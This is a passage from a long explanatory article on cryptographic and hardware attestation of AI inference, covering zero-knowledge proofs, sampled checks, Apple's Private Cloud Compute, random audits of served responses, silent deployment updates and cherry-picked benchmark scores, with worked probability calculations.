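Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company allows texts of up to 16,000 tokens, which would be a large advantage over FlashProve's 1,024. But Attestable labels its benchmarks "alpha results" and, according to Infobae, has not published its code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

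*Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by dcolley (2026), covers two further systems, DeepProve and NanoZK. DeepProve aims to prove all the tokens that a model generates for a prompt. The survey reports that NanoZK's proofs take 24 milliseconds per layer to verify and are about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, an older toolkit. These figures can't be compared directly with FlashProve's 17 seconds, which covers an entire model. They also measure proof size and verification time, whereas the main difficulty is the amount of computation needed to generate the proofs.

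### The proven model and the served model

All these systems have trouble with floating-point arithmetic, which AI services use. Finite-field arithmetic is exact, but floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU may group its additions differently depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests it processes together.

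To avoid this, the prover works with a version of the model that uses whole numbers. FlashProve's version also always chooses the highest-scoring token, while commercial services usually pick at random from the likely ones. So a FlashProve proof supports

$$\text{there are weights } W \text{ such that } W \text{ opens } C \text{ and } y = \hat f_W(x),$$

where $\hat f_W$ is the integer version without random choice. The single-response claim had $f_W$, the computation that the provider actually runs.

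The difference is large enough that, Ticong reports, none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position. The researchers only scored these replies and did not run the full cryptographic verification. The mismatches are not a sign that anyone had swapped the model, because small disagreements add up quickly over a long text. If two versions agree on 99 per cent of tokens, independently at each position, the chance that they agree on all of a 500-token reply is below one per cent.

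A provider could close the gap by serving the integer model. The proof would then match users' answers exactly, but the provider would have to give up random sampling and the fast floating-point software that runs its service. The provider could also loosen the proof's requirements. FlashProve has an alternative scoring policy that accepts some tokens other than the highest-scoring one, but Ticong warns that this gives a narrower assurance. How much narrower probably depends on which model is substituted for the attested one. A smaller model from the same family will often produce tokens that the larger one also scores highly, so a loose policy might accept much of its output.

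Song also objects that integer versions could leak information about hidden values inside the model. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, those failures depend on the hidden values. A customer who sent enough requests could learn something about the values from which proofs were missing, even if each individual proof revealed nothing.

### Proving a random part of the computation

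A provider can save effort by proving only some parts of the computation behind a response, as long as it cannot choose which parts. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider records the computation in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which one short value fixes many entries, any of which the provider can later reveal. The verifier then inspects entries along randomly chosen paths. In tests on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, an image model, this reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds.

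Song's FlashProve-Next uses sampling to get rid of the integer model as well. Song has no stated connection with Anthropic, although the name suggests a sequel, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. The provider serves the model in ordinary floating point while software records the inputs and outputs of each block, such as a matrix product or an attention step. After the response is finished, the provider commits to the whole record. A hash of that commitment then selects the blocks to prove, and blocks that take more computation are more likely to be picked.

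For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output precisely from the recorded inputs. It then checks that the recorded output lies within a margin that allows for the rounding of that one operation. Rounding errors don't build up across blocks because each block starts from recorded values. A provider also cannot record one value as a block's output and a different value as the next block's input, because both blocks refer to the same entry in the record.

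The sampling arithmetic is simple. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, then $k$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. With half the computation bad and 105 samples, this is

$$(1/2)^{105} = 2^{-105}.$$

The provider computes the challenge itself and can therefore grind. It can change some random padding in its commitment, get a new selection of blocks, and repeat until the selection happens to avoid the bad ones. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, which at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

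$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41},$$

or about one in two trillion. Song's overall target is $2^{-40}$, which leaves some room for other sources of error in the proof.

This caution is warranted because too few samples make grinding easy. Another sampled system, SLP, checks only three blocks from the interior of the model, and Song puts the time needed to grind SLP's challenges at 12.5 milliseconds. SLP therefore takes its challenges from an outside source of randomness. Song also offers a mode that does this. The provider learns the outside value only after committing, so Song allows for $2^{30}$ draws instead of $2^{64}$ and takes 51 samples instead of the default mode's 105. But the guarantee is weaker. The chance that any draw avoids the bad blocks is at most $2^{30} \times 2^{-51} = 2^{-21}$, about one in two million, and Song's overall target for this mode is $2^{-20}$.

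In the default mode, a full proof draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the processing of the input, the computation behind the generated tokens, and the choice of each token from the model's scores. The pools must be separate because generation can be a small share of the total computation. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generation is only about 5 per cent of the total, so a provider could use a cheaper model for all of the generation and stay far below a threshold of half the total computation.

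### What the threshold tolerates

Song's guarantee applies only when the bad fraction of a pool reaches the threshold, which is one half by default. According to the preprint, a provider can therefore skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or substitute just under half of the generated tokens, in every response and still be accepted.

The formula implies that a single bad block in the sample is enough to fail a proof. If so, a provider just under the threshold would still find it very hard to pass. If 49 per cent of the blocks are bad, each draw succeeds with probability $0.51^{105}$, or about $2^{-102}$. If only 10 per cent of one pool is bad, the probability rises to $0.9^{105}$, about one in 64,000, and a provider that can redraw with little computation will soon have a valid proof. A lower threshold brings such cases under the guarantee, but it requires more samples, and the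 computation needed for proving rises roughly in proportion.

| Threshold for bad computation | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost relative to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song defends the default by arguing that common ways of saving money make most of the computation bad. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, essentially every block is bad. In Song's measurements, reducing the precision of all the matrix products made 68 per cent of the computation bad by direct count. The figure was 100 per cent under the protocol's count, which also treats a block as bad if there is a fault in the blocks that feed it, up to three levels back. A provider that mixed two models to stay just below the threshold would have to keep both in memory and would save at most half of the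 cost.

Song identifies a less reassuring exception, an exotic form of cheating that might save about 70 per cent of the work of processing a prompt while only about 4 per cent of the computation counts as bad. Its effect on answer quality is unmeasured, and Song places it outside the protocol's scope.

Some skipped computation would go undetected however many samples are checked. In a long text, a model gives many earlier words almost no attention, and leaving them out changes the result by no more than ordinary rounding does, so any margin wide enough for honest rounding also allows the omission. For a model with 4 billion parameters and texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that a provider could skip at most 34 to 55 per cent of the computation this way, or 19 to 37 per cent if the system records one additional value. The answers would hardly change, so a customer might not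 mind, but it would be false to say that the provider did all the computation she paid for.

### What FlashProve-Next has demonstrated

The tests support the idea but are small. On five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix products and similar operations fell outside the allowed margin, which suggests that honest providers would rarely fail the check. In another test, the verifier accepted one honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including ones for altered weights, reduced precision, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. Song devised both the system and the attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the verifier would handle a determined opponent's attacks.

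The largest demonstration of a full proof at the intended strength used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. In the weaker mode with outside randomness, generating the proof took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as producing the answer, and verification took about 11 seconds on a CPU. So sampling has not yet made proofs less computationally demanding than FlashProve's, as far as such different models and baselines can be compared. Its main benefit so far is that the proof covers the arithmetic the service actually uses.

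Recording the intermediate values during serving reduced throughput by 1 to 13 per cent on a model with 4 billion parameters, and only one of six test settings met Song's target of 3 per cent. The proof assistant Lean has checked much of the theory, but not the link between the abstract protocol and the code that builds the equations.

### What a valid proof omits

A proof identifies weights only by their commitment, $C$. It shows that these are the weights an evaluator tested only if the evaluation report names the same commitment and the evaluator also had proofs for the test responses. By 2024, researchers had suggested that providers could themselves prove that the weights behind $C$ achieved a stated score on a given test. A user could then compare the commitment in that proof with the one in her own. The researchers were working with models far smaller than today's commercial ones,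 but comparing commitments is trivial at any scale because they are short strings.

The commitment also doesn't show how good the weights are. Song cites work on "Hollow-LLM" showing that a model with a large public architecture can have secret weights that leave most of it idle. Every answer would come from the committed weights and every proof would be valid, but the customer would pay for a large model and get the work of a small one.

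As with any attestation, the answer may still be wrong. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) also points out that FlashProve's proof comes after the reply, so a user may act on a tampered answer before the check fails. According to Song, FlashProve also cannot handle hidden system prompts. To check a response generated with one, the verifier would presumably need to see the model's entire input. FlashProve-Next avoids this by committing to the prompt, though the user still cannot read it.

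And any model could have written a response that arrives without a proof.

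## Why certified responses do not add up to a certified deployment

Providers certify responses or machines one at a time, and a large service may leave most of its responses uncertified to save money. A verifier wants to infer that the uncertified responses came from the same model as the certified ones. Who chose the responses to certify, and when, matters more for that inference than how strong the certificates are.

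### Two providers with the same evidence

An honest provider and a selective provider can publish the same commitment $C$. The honest provider answers every request with the attested model. The selective provider uses the attested model only when it knows that the verifier will check the response, and a cheaper model otherwise. Both supply a valid certificate for every response that the verifier checks.

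Let $E$ stand for all the evidence she collects: the requests she checked, the answers and the certificates. The selective provider handled those requests exactly as the honest one would have, so

$$P(E \mid \text{honest}) = P(E \mid \text{selective}).$$

Any test she applies to $E$ will accept both providers equally often, so a test that passes the honest provider 99 per cent of the time will pass the selective one just as often. Stronger certificates don't help, because the checked responses did come from the attested model in both cases.

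The certificates still provide some evidence of honesty. Suppose a regulator initially gives an 80 per cent chance that a provider is honest, a 15 per cent chance that it is careless and a 5 per cent chance that it is selective. A careless provider's faults affect many responses whether or not anyone checks them, so a few hundred valid certificates practically rule out carelessness. The other two possibilities keep their original ratio of 16 to 1 however many certificates she sees, so the probability of honesty rises to about 94 per cent and that of selectivity to about 6 per cent.

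The argument assumes that some responses go unchecked, that the provider can tell which ones before it answers, and that it has machines to run the cheaper model on. The provider can often easily recognize a check, because outside evaluators tend to use accounts in their own names and well-known test questions.

There is a way around each of the argument's assumptions. Users can check every response. The verifier can make her checks unpredictable, so that the provider must answer before it knows whether a response will be checked. Or she can limit the provider's capacity to run anything other than the attested model, which requires accounting for its chips. Statistical tests of the answers may also expose a substitute model, but Cai and colleagues note that substitution is hard to detect because outsiders can usually only send requests and read replies.

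### What can change while the weights stay the same

A selective provider doesn't need a second model, because changing the system around the weights can affect answers just as much and leaves the digest of the weights the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists parts of that system that can change, which are system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval (the documents a service looks up for the model), access to tools, routing rules and the amount of computation allowed per answer.

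For example, a server can load files that match the digest and then convert them to a less precise number format in memory. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven companies that host models, and only Together AI stated the format for each model. It served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq served the same weights at a precision it did not disclose. Filters vary as well. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's own API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) does not apply that filter. A customer who moves from one to the other gets different behaviour from the same underlying model.

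Providers also change these settings over time, often without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. According to tianpan.co's *Silent Quantization* (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that three overlapping changes had degraded its coding tool Claude Code for weeks before the company traced and reverted them. It had not advertised any of them as a change of model. A developer relying on an evaluation from the month before would have been misled, even though the provider seems to have been careless rather than selective.

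A model's name identifies it even less reliably than a digest does. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, notes that providers disclose such changes in changelogs or on pages about retired models, not in the responses themselves. OpenAI's documents also describe changes to how it serves an unchanged model. The study cites these as one way GPT-4.1 could have changed between two rounds of testing, though the documents do not establish that this happened.

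*The name is not the model*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, tested Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview with 100 harmful requests. The same requests were sent through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to various hosts. A panel of eleven AI models judged that the model had complied with 57 per cent of the requests through OpenRouter and 12 per cent through Google. OpenRouter also lets customers choose between two hosts for this model. Both reported the same dated version, but the model complied with about 27 per cent of the requests on one host and a few per cent on the other. Over twelve days, the compliance rate for that dated version fell from 57 to 19 per cent, by a cruder measure than the panel's.

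The experiment covers one model name and one forwarding company, and the later points in the twelve-day series are single runs of a noisy test. The labels for the two hosts are OpenRouter's own, so the author could not confirm which machines had answered. The author argues that the deciding factor was the prompt or policy around the model, which a digest of the weights would have missed. That may be right, and Google's adjustable safety filters can be ruled out as the cause, since switching them off made almost no difference. But the post does not establish whether the weights were the same, so it is stronger evidence against trusting model names than against trusting digests.

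Providers can address this by committing to more than the weights. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that organisations tie each approved version to a particular deployment and record the settings that materially shape its behaviour, such as prompts, sampling settings, tools and safety layers. Song's commitment already covers much of this, but the first version of FlashProve-Next excludes other models' contributions, such as reasoning summaries or a separate safety classifier's verdicts. Song suggests that providers could publish separate commitments for those models. Lowering the reasoning budget would violate the commitment, but a model could still reason less under the committed prompt without violating it.

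With a wider commitment, every edit to a prompt or filter produces a new value of $C$. This makes silent updates visible, but evaluators then have to decide which updates call for new tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels of response: a full re-evaluation after a marked shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a log entry after a change to a component such as a filter. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and a provider could tune its service to whichever tests define the thresholds.

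### What providers document

Even without cryptography, a provider could state exactly which model version it tested and which it serves, which would at least give a regulator a definite claim to hold it to. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for such statements in the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. To connect an evaluation to the model being served, a provider needs to document the specific version evaluated, an API identifier for the version now answering, and which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the old one's claims. None of the 13 providers documented all three.

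The researchers also ran four small probes of live services:

- They looked for replies that steer away from an unsafe request without refusing it, which a simple count of refusals would miss.
- They compared different endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) for the model DeepSeek V3.
- They compared behaviour in different languages within a single deployment.
- They repeated a test over 30 days, with settings meant to remove random variation.

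Behaviour varied with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. A single model with fixed settings can behave differently in French and English, so variation between languages does not indicate that anything has changed. Variation between endpoints or over a month is more relevant to the whole-deployment claim, because it suggests that "DeepSeek V3" or an unchanged version name may refer to several deployments. The researchers could not attribute any of the variation to a particular cause, because no provider had tied its service to a specific evaluated version.

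Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with a different sample. None of the nine developers they scored gives outsiders a way to trace an API response back to the evaluation of the version that produced it. A lack of testing doesn't explain this, because seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not say which dated API version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, its figures describe. Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed version and states that it evaluated the final release, but some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. One person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author checked the evidence.

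Better documentation is feasible, as the hosting company Replicate shows. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request that version later. This would catch an honest mistake or an unannounced upgrade, but without an attestation the user still has to trust Replicate to run what the hash identifies.

Poor records also make enforcement harder. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites regulatory proceedings in late 2025 over harmful outputs from xAI's model Grok. Nobody could definitively distinguish the version that produced the outputs from the version xAI deployed as a fix, so regulators could not reliably judge the fix.

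### Clients that refuse uncertified machines

If every user's software rejects uncertified responses, the provider has no unchecked responses to serve from a cheaper model. The best-known service of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models too large for iPhones, iPads and Macs. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes it, the user's device does the checking:

1. The device asks for available machines, and a load balancer (a program that spreads work across servers) offers it a small set.
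2. The device checks each machine's hardware certificate and the measurement of its software. The measurement has to match a release in a public append-only log, a record in which anyone can detect a later deletion or alteration.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only machines that passed can read it.

A machine running unlogged software cannot answer because it never receives a request it can read. This is safer than checking a proof after the reply arrives, when the user may already have acted on the reply. It also covers every request the device sends to the service, so the selective provider's strategy no longer works.

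Apple added a further protection it calls target diffusion. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, so someone who controlled a few compromised machines could not steer a chosen person's requests to them. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits considered this an interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before. Target diffusion matters for the whole-deployment claim because a provider who wanted to treat a few users differently would have to do so without knowing who they were.

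Apple designed the arrangement to protect the privacy of people whose devices do the checking, including from its own staff, and the assurance about software serves that purpose. The device accepts any release in the log, so two users may get different releases at the same time. Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a device may use software that no outsider has yet examined. Researchers could discover a bad release later, and Apple could not erase it from the log unnoticed.

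The device's owner also has to trust Apple, which writes both the device software that enforces the check and the software on the servers. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced that the company was releasing source code for the part of the device's software that enforces the check. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, objects that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the servers run the published source. The objection is fair for source code, but Apple also publishes the finished software images, which researchers can match directly to the log. Researchers can therefore examine what is running, though this takes more effort than reading the source.

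In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), both of Google, confirmed in a blog post. Those machines use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip instead of Apple's own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says devices will still accept only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data, the evidence must come from at least two independent manufacturers, which reduces the damage from one stolen signing key. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. If outsiders can read it, they can count the attested machines, which is difficult with AMD's anonymous signing keys. At launch, Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

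None of this helps people outside the arrangement. A company with a certified service for its own devices could run a different model for customers who use a website or a plain API, and the devices could not detect this. So a regulator who wants to know about everything a provider serves learns about only part of it, unless the law or the design of the service forces all clients to refuse uncertified responses.

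Customers can also refuse unsigned responses from ordinary APIs. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an API extension that lets a customer ask for a signed statement linking her request to the response. If she marks the statement as required, a service that cannot supply it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. AEX signatures do not show which weights the provider used or whether it added a hidden prompt, so she would need to insist on a stronger certificate to get evidence about the model.

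When customers request certificates, the provider learns which of them care. It could then send the attested model to those customers and a cheaper one to everyone else. Attaching certificates to all responses would be better. Customers who never check them would then benefit from those who do, as long as the provider could not tell the two groups apart.

With trusted hardware, clients can realistically refuse any uncertified response. This is impractical with zero-knowledge proofs because generating one for every response would take far too much GPU time. A provider without suitable hardware, or a verifier who doesn't trust that hardware, has to rely on proofs for a small share of responses.

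### Random checks

A small share can be enough if the provider has to commit to its answers before anyone knows which ones it will have to prove. The procedure would go as follows:

1. The provider answers requests as usual and keeps a list with a digest of each request and its answer.
2. At the end of a stated period, say a month, it publishes a commitment to the whole list.
3. A random draw that the provider could not have predicted selects some entries.
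4. The provider supplies a proof for each selected entry, showing that the attested model produced that answer.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses this order to check parts of a single response. Its system, SLP, relies on outside randomness to prevent grinding. The same order works for checking whole responses from a service.

Let $p$ be the fraction of responses on the list that came from a substitute. As with the sampled blocks in FlashProve-Next, $n$ independent draws all miss the substitutes with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

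$$D = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

To reach a given $D$, she needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-D)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For 95 per cent detection, the numerator is about $-3$, and for small $p$ the denominator is close to $-p$, so she needs roughly $3/p$ checks. The last column of the table gives the proving work for a service with 10 million responses in the period, as a share of the GPU time spent serving them. It assumes each proof takes 72 times as long as serving the response, the ratio the FlashProve team measured for processing prompts.

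| Share of responses substituted | Checks for 95% detection | Proving work relative to serving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% (1,000 in 10 million) | 29,956 | 22% |

The cost of detecting substitution on a commercially useful scale is negligible. A provider that wants to cut its computing bill noticeably has to substitute well over one per cent of its responses, and 299 proofs a month would probably expose it. The number of checks depends on $p$, not on the size of the service, as Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) also observe in *IMMACULATE*. A service with a billion responses needs the same 299 checks to detect one per cent substitution, so the relative cost falls as the service grows.

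The formula assumes that the same response can come up twice. Drawing without repeats, as Lim and Yong do, is slightly more efficient, and the exact detection probability for $k$ substitutes among $N$ responses is

$$D = 1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With 1,000 substitutes in a list of 10 million, this saves fewer than 50 of the 29,956 checks. The difference matters only when the verifier checks a sizeable share of the list.

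If all 299 checks pass, the verifier can say that a provider who substituted one per cent of its responses would probably have failed at least one check, but she can't rule out substitution. The regulator who had put the probability of selectivity at 6 per cent can now lower that estimate, because a selective provider no longer produces the same evidence as an honest one. If she assumes that a selective provider would substitute one per cent of its responses, her estimate falls to about 0.3 per cent. If she assumes it would substitute only one response in 10,000, the checks would have a 3 per cent chance of catching it, and her estimate should hardly change.

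Random checks are a poor defence for anyone the provider singles out. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single substituted response among 10 million, a verifier would have to check 9.5 million. Sampling each customer's traffic separately helps. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million responses were substituted, and all of them went to one hospital that received 100,000 responses in total. One per cent of the hospital's responses would be substituted, so 299 random checks on them would have the same chance of finding a substitution as nearly 30,000 checks across all 10 million.

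The calculation so far assumes that a check always catches a substituted response. If a check catches one only with probability $q$, the verifier has to replace $p$ with $pq$. Guo and colleagues consider a pessimistic case in which the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and each check catches a bad response only 1 per cent of the time, so the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. In Lim and Yong's largest test, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a proof covers three parts of the computation chosen at random from 161, along with two fixed parts at the beginning and end. If just one of the 161 parts is wrong, $q$ is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent, and the verifier would need about 16,000 checks to find substitution in 1 per cent of responses. If the provider swaps the whole model, nearly every part is wrong and $q$ is close to 1.

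Repeated audits raise the chance of detection in the same way. If each audit has a 1.9 per cent chance of detecting a given fault, Lim and Yong calculate that 37 audits would give a 50 per cent chance of finding it and 160 would give a 95 per cent chance. This holds only if each audit makes its own draw. Their system can combine several requests in one proof. Combining twelve requests cut the proving time by a factor of 6.5, but the twelve then share a single draw.

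### What random checking requires

The calculation is simple, but its assumptions are harder to meet. The list must be complete, and the provider must be unable to predict or influence the draw, or to decline to prove a bad response.

If the provider leaves substituted responses off the list, no draw can select them. The provider must also not add invented entries, since padding the list to twice its real length halves $p$ and doubles the number of checks needed. Ordinary logs are not enough, because they record that a request took place but not which weights answered it, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out. An auditor who has only the provider's log also cannot independently verify that it is complete.

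Users can help detect omissions because they know which requests they sent. If the provider commits to the list of responses with a Merkle tree, it can give any user a short proof that her response is included. By the same formula, if one per cent of responses are missing and 299 randomly chosen users check for theirs, there is a 95 per cent probability that at least one will find hers missing. She then has to convince others that the response existed. A signed receipt like Guan's would help with this, even though it provides no evidence about the weights. A provider that could guess which users never check could still omit their responses, so it would help if users' software checked automatically.

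Lim and Yong require an independent service to record exactly one commitment before the random value used for the draw exists. The value can come from the auditor or from a public beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. If the provider could register several lists and pick one after seeing the value, or choose which of the beacon's past values to use, it could search for a favourable draw. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes another scheme of sampled checks, shows that fresh randomness after the commitment protects the verifier even if the provider knows the sampling rule in advance. *ReplayAudit* (2026) attaches the same condition to its formula for checking records of a model's fine-tuning.

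Guo and colleagues' design does not need a list. A trusted auditor sends requests as if she were an ordinary user and asks for proofs after the answers arrive. Their prototype slowed the server by about 1 per cent. But they assume that the provider cannot distinguish the auditor's requests from other traffic, which is what a selective provider tries to do. They also assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 per cent of queries, because its motive is to save money or overcharge. That is reasonable for a company cutting costs, but not for one that targets a few users. If the auditor instead samples real traffic after the answers have been sent, she does not have to disguise her requests, but she may have to see users' private requests and answers to check the proofs. A service could reduce this problem by letting the affected users check the proofs themselves.

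A provider can still refuse to produce proofs. Once it has seen which responses were drawn, it knows which proofs would expose it and can blame a technical fault for not producing them. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for missing proofs to whoever runs the scheme, but that choice determines whether the scheme works. A provider that substitutes one per cent of its responses should expect about three of them among 299 draws. If the rules excuse up to three missing proofs, it will escape about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they excuse none.

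The safest rule is to count every missing proof as a failed check, and an honest provider could accept this if its proofs were reliable enough. At Song's target of one failure in about a million responses, the provider would expect 0.0003 failures in 299 checks and 0.03 in 30,000. Current systems that prove an integer or fixed-point version of the model fall far short of this target when the service itself runs in floating point. In Lim and Yong's tests, the two versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model ranked the same next token highest only about 85 per cent of the time. Until the two versions agree more often, this rule would penalise honest providers unless they serve exactly the version they can prove.

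The size of the penalty matters as well, because a provider that expects only a small fine may decide that substitution is worth the risk. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that even light checking deters cheating, because a single detection would permanently destroy a provider's reputation. In its example, a client who checks 10 of a computation's 1,000 blocks has about a 65 per cent chance of detecting cheating if 100 blocks are bad. The argument is plausible where customers can easily switch to a competitor. Otherwise, a contract or a regulator has to provide the deterrent, and at 65 per cent detection the penalty would have to exceed about one and a half times the provider's gain from cheating.

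## How readings can be cherry-picked when every certificate is valid

A provider that serves exactly the model it declares can still mislead people by choosing which test results to publish. Suppose it commits to weights with the value $C$, runs them on a set of questions $D$, and proves the score. The proof supports the claim

$$\text{there are weights } W \text{ such that } W \text{ opens } C \text{ and } \text{score}(W, D) = s.$$

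The proof is valid whether the provider made one run or forty, and a verifier who checks it cannot tell which. If the provider made forty runs and published the best, the score is genuine but probably too high.

### What a provider can choose

The developer's most obvious choice is which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to test. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer typically ends up with several candidates that do well on different tasks. The developer can also choose the prompts and tools. An entry on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, can combine a model with software that lets it work on code, so the same weights could appear in several entries. Even with all of this fixed, a different random seed changes the model's wording and so slightly changes the score.

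The provider may also be able to choose the questions. *ZK-SR117* (2026) is a design that lets banks prove facts about their lending models to regulators. The examiner supplies a random value that determines which records the bank tests, but the bank could remove awkward records before the value arrives. The proof would still verify because it covers only the records the bank committed to. There is even less protection if the data holder draws the sample itself, because, as *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) points out, nobody else saw the draw.

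Choosing when to stop a test or which period to report also allows cherry-picking. Suppose a statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when the tester looks at the results once, at the end. If she looks at five equally spaced points and stops at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. Arena (2026), the new name of Chatbot Arena's operator, tests an unreleased model until its rating is stable or the provider withdraws it, so the provider can stop a test that is going badly. Similarly, a company that measures its refusal rate every month and publishes only the best month of the year has in effect made twelve attempts.

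Selection can also make a provider look worse. Anthropic reports the highest dangerous-capability score from several internal model versions, which errs on the side of caution. Readers know about this practice because the company discloses it.

### How much selection adds

Suppose twenty models would each answer 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and the provider tests each one on its own fresh draw of 1,000 questions. The standard error of a score, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

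$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145,$$

or 1.45 percentage points. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is

$$70 + 1.87 \times 1.45 \approx 72.7.$$

The winner is no better than the other nineteen, and its expected score on new questions is still 70. A customer who compares the 72.7 with the 71.5 that a competitor got from a single test would probably choose the worse model.

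Selection does more damage to tests with a pass mark. Imagine a safety test that an unsafe model passes by luck 5 per cent of the time. If the provider runs twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The provider can then prove, truthfully, that the model passed.

| Independent attempts | Expected best score (true skill 70%) | Chance of at least one false pass |
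|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 71.7 | 23% |
| 20 | 72.7 | 64% |
| 50 | 73.3 | 92% |
| 100 | 73.6 | 99% |

As the number of attempts grows, the best score rises slowly, but a false pass soon becomes almost certain. Better tests reduce both effects. Using four times as many questions halves the expected gain from twenty attempts, to about 1.35 points. Lowering the false-pass rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent cuts the chance of at least one false pass in twenty attempts to 2 per cent.

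These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is unrealistic for variants of one model that all answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every variant scores well. When the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the expected gain shrinks to

$$1.87 \times 1.45 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

The right value of $\rho$ is hard to determine. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained five variants of a small model and tested them on two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 across all the questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the plain average of the two benchmark scores, which is closer to how leaderboards rank models. Most of the luck in that average comes from the smaller benchmark, where the variants agreed less. The gain from twenty attempts would be 0.9 points at a correlation of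 0.90 and 2.0 points at 0.46. The correlation for the average rose to 0.92 when they allowed for luck in which subjects the larger benchmark covers, as well as in which questions.

An outsider knows neither the correlation nor the number of hidden variants. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a provider could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks, and examined 394 cases in which one provider's model ranked just above another's. Only three of the leads were significant even assuming no hidden variants. One of these, the top model's lead, would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants if every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.56, or with up to 8 under a stricter version of the calculation. It would not be significant with 27,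 the number of variants Meta tested on Chatbot Arena. The calculation does not estimate how many variants the provider tried.

Some inflation occurs even when every score is public, because people pay most attention to the winner. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 5,000 random samples of about 270 tasks, reranked all 173 entries on each, and measured how far that sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller sample size, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2 per cent was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These figures cover only selection among published entries, so hidden variants would add to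 them.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

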